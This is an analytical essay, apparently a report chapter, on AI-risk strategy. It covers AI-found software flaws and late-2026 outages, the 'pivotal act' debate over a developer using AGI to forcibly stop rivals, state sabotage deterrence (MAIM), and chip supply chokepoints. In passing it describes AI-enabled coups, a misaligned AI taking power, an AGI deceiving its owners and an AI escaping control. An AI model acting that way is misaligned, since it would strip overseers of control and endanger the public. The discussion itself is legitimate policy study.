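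Anthropic's early partners did not have long before other models caught up. In the same month that Mythos Preview debuted, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model whose jump in cyber ability UK AISI had noted. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that there was any head start. His *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, calls it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He may be right about finding flaws, but Mythos Preview may still have been ahead at exploiting them, since it was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks on networks. Open models took longer to catch up, and even Kimi K3 fell short on the hardest exploits.

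Other people seem to be finding the same flaws. The OpenSSH developers told users they would release fixes more often because, in several cases, a researcher had independently discovered a flaw that an AI had already found. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, although the rise may have been less sudden than it looks because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

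### The outages of November 2026

Repair carries risks of its own, and some commentators saw proof of this in a series of failures in mid-November. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026) give the causes that the affected organisations named:

- On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed. The company blamed an undetected software defect that changes in network traffic and reduced server capacity had exposed.
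- On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for almost five hours. A contractor had been replacing old equipment in Arkansas, and a flood of data overwhelmed an older system.
- On 16 November JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delays in bank transactions.
- On 17 November Apple blamed an internal update for its outage, and the National Security Agency blamed routine maintenance for a slowdown.

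Many people suspected a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, attributes them to decades-old infrastructure and the pace of AI-driven patching. The patching explanation is plausible, but none of the organisations mentioned a security patch, and the work in Arkansas replaced copper wire with fibre optic cable. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

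The outages are therefore weak evidence about AI and stronger evidence that old systems can fail when somebody changes them. This risk limits how fast defenders can fix flaws, even when AI finds them. Arun Sundararajan, another professor at the university, told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up as much. Attackers don't face the same limit, because they have no reason to care whether a bank's computers keep working.

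A discovery that broke the encryption protecting most communications and payments would be a more serious test. It would resemble one of Bostrom's black balls, because fixing individual programs would not help until people replaced the encryption itself. AI companies have recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography. In early December, Reuters reported the American government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

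## Objections to stopping rivals by force

If defenses cannot keep up with careless developers, somebody may want to stop those developers by force. Yudkowsky's argument leaves open who may do that and what would happen to a company that planned to. Andrew Critch addressed both questions in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin".

Critch kept meeting people who thought that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project. Some joked about melting the chip factories, but at least a dozen seriously told him that a company would have to use force because otherwise nobody would shut the projects down. He counted any actual or threatened violation of private property or the norms of public communication as force, even if nobody was injured. His examples were destroying competitors' data, sending tiny robots to wreck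 their hardware, generating media campaigns to get them shut down by law, and demonstrating some frightening power in order to bargain with it.

### The step Critch rejects

He set out the argument he had heard in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
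3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop ways of destroying the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step. He accepts the second if "the group allows" becomes "the world allows", but then the third no longer follows, because people outside the group could stop the rivals. He expected a company to develop abilities well before AGI that influential outsiders had thought impossible. The company could show these abilities to the outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation, so the company would not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

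This is logically right about the three steps, but Yudkowsky's fuller argument adds the premise that people cannot stop the rivals without AI. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* made much the same point. The reader thought that supporters of pivotal acts are not committing a fallacy but are more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

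John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, supported the pessimism with the example of gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments have not banned it, despite frightening results and plenty of ideas for regulating it. He expected AI to be even harder to regulate, because everyone knows what a plague looks like but the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because a huge industry depends on AI but not on gain-of-function research. Another reader feared that impressive demonstrations of AI would attract far more investment than regulation.

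A year later Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to banning AI research than he had expected, though there was still no ban and none in prospect. The comparison with viruses may also mislead, as one of Critch's readers argued. A dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, but an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the state itself, and states act to protect themselves.

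Critch's route needs time. A commenter imagined a company whose AI reports that another project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. A day is too short to pass a law, so outsiders would have to be persuaded by evidence from weaker systems, and be ready to act, before the dangerous systems existed.

### What the intention costs

Critch's other objection applies even if the act would work. A company preparing to shut down all the others must hire people willing to do it, and he thought this would go badly for years before anyone had an AGI to use. Staff would treat neighbouring institutions as adversaries, and those institutions would stop cooperating with them. As the company grew, its feeling of "us against the world" would weaken. New recruits would voice ordinary doubts, and their colleagues would begin to suspect that they meant to abandon the plan. If the team obtained a powerful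 technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down.

Rivals would probably find out about a plan to stop them by force, because people change jobs and talk. If they believed that the winner would destroy the rest, they would have more reason to race and take risks. They would also fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch added in a later post that a company with such a plan should worry about its own employees. Someone prepared to violate other people's property rights for the greater good might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the employer.

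Critch offered no cases to support these predictions about how people behave. One critic replied that developers already have more than enough reasons to race, so the intention to act unilaterally would add little. The critic also thought that a company's early attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would advise its owners for or against a unilateral act depending on whether it was a good idea. But the harms Critch describes arise before there is an aligned AGI to consult, and they depend on what rivals believe. Rivals have no way to check that another developer's AI is aligned, or that its owners will listen to it.

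One commenter made the more moderate proposal that nobody should found a company to stop its rivals, but that a responsible team that finds itself able to stop all the others should do so. The commenter argued that a team in that position could infer that AI had advanced quickly and that regulation had failed to prevent this. The team would still have to weigh the risk that its own AI was misaligned against the risk that somebody else would build a misaligned one if it waited. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in this judgment.

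Even if the teams were unbiased, having several of them would raise the risk, because one could act while the others waited. Suppose five developers could each attempt the act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

### Who should hold the means

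Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to shut down out-of-control AI in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and need no nuclear explosion, which would do less collateral damage than bombs. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such technology. Invading other people's property is frightening enough when humans plan it, and if an AGI plans it or carries it out, there is the further danger that the AGI is deceiving its owners.

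Yudkowsky called the first idea "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to first get gain-of-function research banned, which he thought should be vastly simpler, and then come back to the harder task. Otherwise, he said, the idea was a fairy tale about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world.

Another reader thought both men were describing ends of a single range. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this view and said that technical ability mostly helps people do good on their own, while political ability mostly helps them respect boundaries and obtain consent.

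Critch cares more about consent than official status. An early version of his post referred to "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and a reader complained that people use the word to blur different accusations, such as that something is unsafe, against the rules, or not allowed by the boss. Critch agreed and replaced the word with a reference to support from "a broader base of consensual actors". A government that seized the same devices and used them without consulting anyone would not obviously pass that test either.

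### The day after

A commenter responding to Critch also asked what a developer would do after destroying everyone else's chips. The commenter argued that every government would then regard the developer as an enemy and try to destroy it. Unless it could defend itself, other countries would rebuild their factories and resume the race with more hostility than before. The commenter concluded that the act would require an AI able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and afterwards a team able either to govern or to win over existing governments. Building such an AI safely did not seem much easier than solving alignment completely. If so, the main reason for preferring a limited pivotal act, that it requires less progress on alignment than giving an AI full control of the future, largely disappears.

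Wentworth answered that an act to stop rivals need not provoke governments. Propaganda written by an AGI might win them over, or tiny machines that are nearly impossible to eradicate might destroy GPUs and do nothing else. He offered these examples to show that the range of possible acts was wider than his critic assumed, and did not claim that they were good plans. After the machines were released, governments would still face a company that had overridden them once and could do so again.

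Governments would feel threatened because, as Christiano argued, the power to restrict the world's computers is also the power to dictate a new world order. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he doesn't describe governments as wise, and he grants that stopping powerful AI by policy would be an unusual success historically and that the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence in humanity. But he still thinks policy is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive by any route. He argues that preferring a developer's takeover to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about the details of the political situation, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have it.

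Governments would have good reason to fear a developer that could stop its rivals by force. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can usually stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did those jobs might not refuse. The research organisation Forethought warns in its 2025 work on *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rose Hadshar, one of its researchers, also expects slower routes to the same end, as economic inequality grows and AI erodes people's ability to understand what is going on. A developer that banned everyone else's AI and kept its own would be well placed to gain power either way.

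A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that such a coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize control and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A developer that used AI to stop its rivals would face the same risk. Whether the AI handed control back afterwards would be evidence of whether alignment had worked, but it would come too late to correct a failure.

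The best reply to the objection about concentrated power is that the developer could use its power only to end the danger. An essay that Bensinger helped to edit argues that researchers can recognize the moral hazard, end the period of acute risk first, and leave every lasting decision about the future until there is no longer any hurry. This is good advice for a developer who intends to follow it, but other people would have to trust the developer to do so.

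One alignment researcher tried to give them something firmer, by drafting rules that a company could announce in advance:

- It would never make anyone predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it.
- It would obey international law, except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.
- It would compensate economies that it disrupted, and keep out of international conflicts unless there were massive violations of human rights.
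- It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue for true conclusions with valid arguments.

The draft requires more of alignment than melting GPUs does, because the AI must find plans that respect all these limits. A critic noticed that the first rule still allowed the company to punish people who had not helped it, and the researcher agreed that the rules should forbid threats. The critic was more worried about the exception for catastrophes. John von Neumann had argued for a preemptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union by reasoning that seemed compelling to him, and the critic asked what evidence should satisfy everybody else when someone claims that only a drastic act can save the world.

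### Wentworth's comparison

Wentworth accepted that the intention has costs, but thought Critch had made the wrong comparison. Critch had listed only the problems with aiming at a unilateral act, while Wentworth wanted to compare how much that aim and the aim of a multilateral act would each lower the chance of extinction. He thought it would be much harder to get all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation, without the fear and panic that would precede it. Wentworth saw the point, but still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react, and that this difference would far outweigh everything Critch had mentioned.

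Some arithmetic shows where they differ. Suppose a developer plans a unilateral act. With probability u it carries out the act and succeeds, and with probability f it tries and causes a catastrophe. Otherwise the world depends on politics, which succeeds with probability m′. If nobody had planned such an act, politics would have succeeded with probability m. The plan improves the odds only if

u + (1 − u − f) × m′ > m

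Critch's costs are the difference between m and m′, together with whatever part of f comes from haste. Take invented values of 10 per cent for u and 20 per cent for f, so that an attempt fails twice as often as it works:

| Chance that politics succeeds if nobody plans an act (m) | Chance after somebody plans one (m′) | Overall chance with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 31% |
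| 30% | 20% | 24% |

Even a reckless plan to stop rivals by force improves the odds if a political solution is nearly hopeless, and the fear it causes then hardly matters. But if a political solution has a 30 per cent chance of working, the plan has almost no net benefit even if it frightens nobody, and it does harm if it lowers that chance by ten percentage points.

Wentworth's estimate also implies that the multilateral route has at most a one per cent chance of success, since "multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred and no probability exceeds 100 per cent. His conclusion is sound if that is true. The failure to regulate gain-of-function research is some evidence that the chance is low, but one such failure is not nearly enough to show that it is one per cent or less.

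Better evidence would come from watching how governments respond as AI becomes more alarming, and so far that evidence is mixed. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended a deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) noted that they knew they faced a gridlocked Congress and a hard geopolitical reality. But after Yudkowsky told the sponsors of a proposed American moratorium on data centres that an AI could kill people just as easily from another country, they added a restriction on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He wrote that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than he had been led to believe.

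The effect of intending to stop rivals is harder to observe. No leading developer has announced that it means to shut down the others, so nobody can compare how its rivals behaved before and after such an announcement. It would help to know whether companies speed up in similar cases, such as when a competitor claims that its lead will soon be decisive.

### Whether to make the idea taboo

Critch hoped his post would reduce joking about such plans, since outsiders might take the jokes seriously. Bensinger thought that discouraging talk of pivotal acts could itself be dangerous. Many people already see the idea as villainous, he said. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need such an act, making the idea still harder to discuss would slightly improve the odds if no act is needed, but amount to giving up if one is. He thought Critch should instead promote his own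 alternative, a pivotal process carried out by many institutions, and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts.

Bensinger gave two further reasons. First, a developer that has never been able to talk about the problem will have to improvise when it arises, and he feared a rushed plan more than one that people had criticised for decades. Second, a policy that is unlikely to cause harm may still be likely to be followed by harm. Early in the pandemic, American regulators blocked some COVID-19 tests. This reduced the harm that bad tests might cause, but the lack of testing did far more damage. In the same way, a rule that slowed the most cautious AGI project might make that project safer but increase the danger to everyone.

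Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent, which is too high to ignore. He doubted that the idea was stigmatised where it mattered. The wider public would be suspicious of it, but he thought that sharp, dramatic solutions were the orthodoxy on LessWrong and that people there dismissed gentler ones as naive. Bensinger, who gave processes the same chance, proposed that each side publicly encourage people to consider the other's option.

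Bensinger's point about discussion and Critch's about intentions can both be right, because openly analysing an act affects rivals very differently from building a company around one. A plan that keeps the act in reserve falls between the two. A commenter proposed that a developer should build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to hold the means of shutting down dangerous projects, and act alone only if that failed. The commenter admitted that the developer could give up on governments very early, which would make acting alone the real plan. Rivals could not tell whether a developer was keeping the act in reserve or intended it from the start.

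### What MIRI and the developers say

After "AGI Ruin" appeared, a MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, recommended that frontier AI companies aim for whichever pivotal act was easiest to align and still sufficient to end the period of acute risk. A reader objected that such an act would require extremely good judgment, and that these companies had shown bad judgment by pushing the frontier at all.

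MIRI now favors an international halt, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda from its governance team, calls the most credible way to avoid extinction. The agenda recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor frontier development and enforce limits on it, which is close to the idea that Critch accepted. It describes a separate scenario in which the United States races ahead and takes unilateral control of the world's AI development, but it concentrates on the halt.

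Yudkowsky went further in April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at the house of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguished force that people can predict and avoid, as they can under a working legal system, from force that may come from anyone at any time. He argued that only the first kind, backed by states and applied everywhere, could prevent superintelligence.

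Read literally, that rules out a company melting the world's GPUs. But he was arguing against attacks by individuals, and one of his main reasons does not apply to a pivotal act. An attack on one company fails because the others buy its chips and carry on, whereas a pivotal act, if it worked, would stop them all. The essay is therefore not a clear retraction. His test still counts against such acts, since a developer that struck without warning would be the kind of unpredictable source of force that he says people rightly fear. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought he relied too much on states, which can also use force capriciously. As an example, the reader said that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules that the king was breaking.

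Critch wrote in 2022 that he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. Their silence since then is only weak evidence that they have no such plan, because a company that had one would have good reason not to mention it. Anthropic's *2028* paper proposes that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, not that they attack them, but those governments may not find that reassuring.

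## Threats of sabotage between states

A government that believes a rival is about to dominate it with AI may act before it knows whether the rival means well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that other states would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that this threat would keep states from trying. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

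If they are right, premise 5 is doubtful, because states could stop dangerous projects without any aligned AI, using the spies, hackers and, at worst, missiles they already have.

### How the threat would work

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, perhaps including weapons that disarm nuclear arsenals. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, and other governments could not rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by American promises. If the developers lost control of the AI instead, the AI itself would endanger those governments. Both risks give them a reason to act before the project succeeds.

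The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with milder steps gives its rival chances to back down and may learn that those steps are enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect this to stay stable unaided. They and their supporters want governments to:

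- make clear which AI projects they would not tolerate, and what would follow
- keep discussing those limits as the technology changes
- build data centres away from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid making their own projects proof against sabotage
- accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone

A country may be safer if it leaves its most valuable technology exposed to sabotage, because a rival that can no longer stop a project by hacking must either accept it or bomb it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

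The original paper mixed a prediction that states will behave this way with a recommendation that they should. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separated the two and broke the prediction into steps, with the United States in the lead and China feeling threatened. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, a 60 per cent chance that China will then mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The estimate leaves out the outcome that supporters of the threat would like best, in which American leaders foresee the attacks and never race, so China has no need to attack.

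### Seeing a project in time

A state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is useless if the state can't detect the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably observing AI projects is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers may learn to spread training over many sites or hide it underground. Even if a foreign government can see the data centers, it may misjudge what the AI inside them can do.

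In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the researcher David Abecassis argues that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can gain abilities after training, when engineers give it better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but Abecassis sees a circular problem. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a convincing threat until they can see what they would be sabotaging.

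Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the regime can begin with ordinary espionage and later move to agreed inspection. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and the two writers describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". Their reply works only while these conditions last, and the leading companies have commercial reasons to tighten their security whatever their governments prefer.

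The threat of sabotage also depends on the speed of takeoff, and works best if takeoff lasts between a few months and a few years. Abecassis considers it plausible that AI systems doing their own research could reach a decisive level in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Delaney points out that a very slow takeoff also weakens the case, because the United States may then never gain enough of a lead to frighten China into attacking.

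### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has proposed a specific trigger, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But AI takes over research gradually. If it did 60 per cent of the work one year, 80 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after, China would have no obvious point at which to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing, in which a rival takes many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

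Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as ill-defined as "AGI" would not work. Delaney similarly points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response.

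Those examples support vague threats less well than they seem to. Bringing down a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice. The aircraft intrusions are a closer match to AI research, but vague threats limit them without ending them. Unlike small intrusions into airspace, which do not add up to a conquest, small advances in AI research could add up to superintelligence.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to producing advanced chips or gathering enough compute for frontier training, since outsiders can observe both more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

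### Whether sabotage stops a project or delays it

Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that an action will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the opponent suffer for it even if it succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous, and MAIM starts as denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage is effective enough for denial to work. Engineers who discover that a training run has been corrupted can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

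He has also watched tabletop exercises in which players acted out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but did not stop it. If each side lost a quarter of its working time to sabotage, for example, a three-year project would take four years.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised a related objection. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Only a harsher punishment would change this calculation, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

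Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival must spend heavily on protecting itself, which slows its research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores every warning, other governments learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the standoff will hold "for some years" until states can verify one another's conduct, so its value depends on whether that verification works.

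### The risk of war

Sabotage meant to prevent a war might start one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the version of Delaney's review published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile was nuclear.

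A simple calculation shows how narrow the opportunity to attack may be. Let p be the chance that the rival project would lead to domination, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and e the chance that the attack would start a major war. Leaders who consider war and domination equally bad should attack if

p × q > e

The values below are invented.

| Stage of the rival project | p | q | Largest acceptable risk of war |
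|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with unclear aims | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Late, nearly complete | 80% | 5% | 4% |

If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, it would be worth making only in the middle stage. Attacking earlier would risk war over a danger that might never arise, and a government that recognised the danger late would have missed its chance.

How much risk of war to accept also depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a threat of sabotage leads either to nuclear war or to a long joint slowdown, and that war would be a total loss, which is probably an exaggeration. Someone who thinks alignment has a 20 per cent chance of success in a race and 60 per cent after a slowdown should favor the threat unless the chance of war exceeds 67 per cent. For someone who puts those chances at 80 and 90 per cent, the limit is 11 per cent.

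### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks or may lack each of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable event | Progress comes in small steps |
| The target can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| The victim knows who attacked | An attack using AI may have no clear author |
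| The means to strike back survive | Nobody knows whether they would |
| Striking back almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI may escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this irrelevant because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it is finished. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts show that states will act early against a technology they fear, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons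 to retaliate with.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says MAIM is more dangerous than Cold War deterrence. He thinks the superpowers avoided war because neither could strike first and escape the consequences, and that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on a standing threat to strike first. He and two RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost paranoidly. They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

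Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up in research, and disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Such protection is close to the opposite of the vulnerability that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to preserve. Mazarr's proposal relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that gives anyone total dominance. If he is wrong, a well-protected leader would be much harder to stop.

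### What governments have declared

In 2026 the United States does not seem to be acting as if it expects sabotage. According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, President Trump answered "Whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down. An executive order of November 2025 had already described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, likens the two countries to drivers in a game of chicken, each waiting for the other to swerve.

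Openly seeking to lead in AI is different from seeking sole control of superintelligence, but a worried rival may ignore the difference. China does not seem to be that worried yet. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see no approaching moment of strategic defeat and regard the competition as gradual, with the use of AI in the economy mattering as much as the strongest model. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that threats of sabotage will become the default as nations wake up to the possibility. So far the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some leaders talk about AI as a contest with one winner.

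### A single developer under threat

Christiano argued that governments would have reason to fear a developer able to restrict the world's computers. They could sabotage such a developer, whether a company or a state, before it succeeded. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would therefore have to succeed against intelligence services as well as competing laboratories.

The threat of sabotage makes it harder to stop rival developers but does not rule it out. As Mazarr and his colleagues observed, whoever reaches superintelligence before an attack lands can prevent the attack. A very fast takeoff could give a developer that chance. The threat matters most when a large lead builds up over months, giving foreign spies time to notice.

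### Projects that nobody expects to win

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would be alarmed by a state that let AIs design their successors with little human oversight, since everyone would suffer if it lost control. A red line at fully automated research would apply to such a project whether or not its AI was aligned. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study that models the race as a series of games, likewise finds that adding shared dangers such as misalignment to the games could create conditions for cooperation.

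Fear of a rival's victory, however, gives states a reason to sabotage whoever is ahead. One defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, wrote that states have less reason to sabotage one another if the gap between them stays small. But several developers a few months apart could each run a misaligned AI. Sabotage might even slow a careful leader and let a careless follower overtake it. The same defender wrote that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. Theft would protect the thief from domination, but it would also give a second state a dangerous system.

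The threat of sabotage also weakens as training takes less compute. Suppose a dangerous AI first requires 100,000 chips, enough to fill a data centre that satellites can find. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, about 1,200 chips would be enough after four years. If it falls sixteenfold a year, about 400 would be enough after two. Supporters of MAIM recognise this problem and suggest that states might agree to keep their compute in a few large sites, but a group that wanted to escape notice would not join. A foreign government could not threaten sabotage until it learned that a few hundred chips in an ordinary building were training a dangerous AI.

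## Halting rivals through the chip supply chain

Even a few hundred chips in an ordinary building were made in a factory and sold by somebody, and very few firms can make such chips. If states could use those firms to stop rivals, nobody would need an AI to do it, and premise 5 would be false. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that modern states could find and monitor all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones, with little effect on ordinary computers.

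Yudkowsky's remark that "GPUs are everywhere" fairly describes existing chips, but very few places can make more. A halt would have to deal with both the existing chips and the production of new ones.

### How an AI chip is made

Design is the first step and the easiest to enter. Nvidia dominates the market, but Google announced its own chip in 2016, and Alibaba, Amazon and eventually Microsoft followed, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, which it is keeping for internal use (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*).

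Most of these companies own no chip factories. They send their designs to a manufacturer, which prints them layer by layer onto discs of very pure silicon called wafers. The printing process, lithography, projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, puts their price at about $200 million each and says they have remote kill switches, mostly in case somebody invades Taiwan.

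Taiwan matters because TSMC, which is based there, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

The processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so manufacturers place stacks of fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, beside it in the same package. Three firms make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC does much of the packaging.

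| Step | Main firms | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | United States, China |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and others | Taiwan |

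EUV machines are the narrowest chokepoint. High-bandwidth memory is a more selective one, since it matters most for training. Most of the training chips listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) use it, while several chips built for inference (running finished models) do not. The exception among the training chips is made by Cerebras and is so large that it holds its memory on the chip itself.

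China has some leverage too, because it is the largest refiner of rare earths. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen and two Berkeley colleagues point out that only a few countries supply the refined rare earths that the industry also needs.

### New chips and existing chips

Blocking one of these steps would cut the flow of new chips but leave existing chips in place. A forecaster estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, using Kokotajlo's settings. By default, AI that can fully automate coding arrives in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, automated coding arrives in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. The forecaster warned that the result depends heavily on the date of the freeze, because a later freeze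 leaves developers with more chips. The model also rests on informed guesses, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates.

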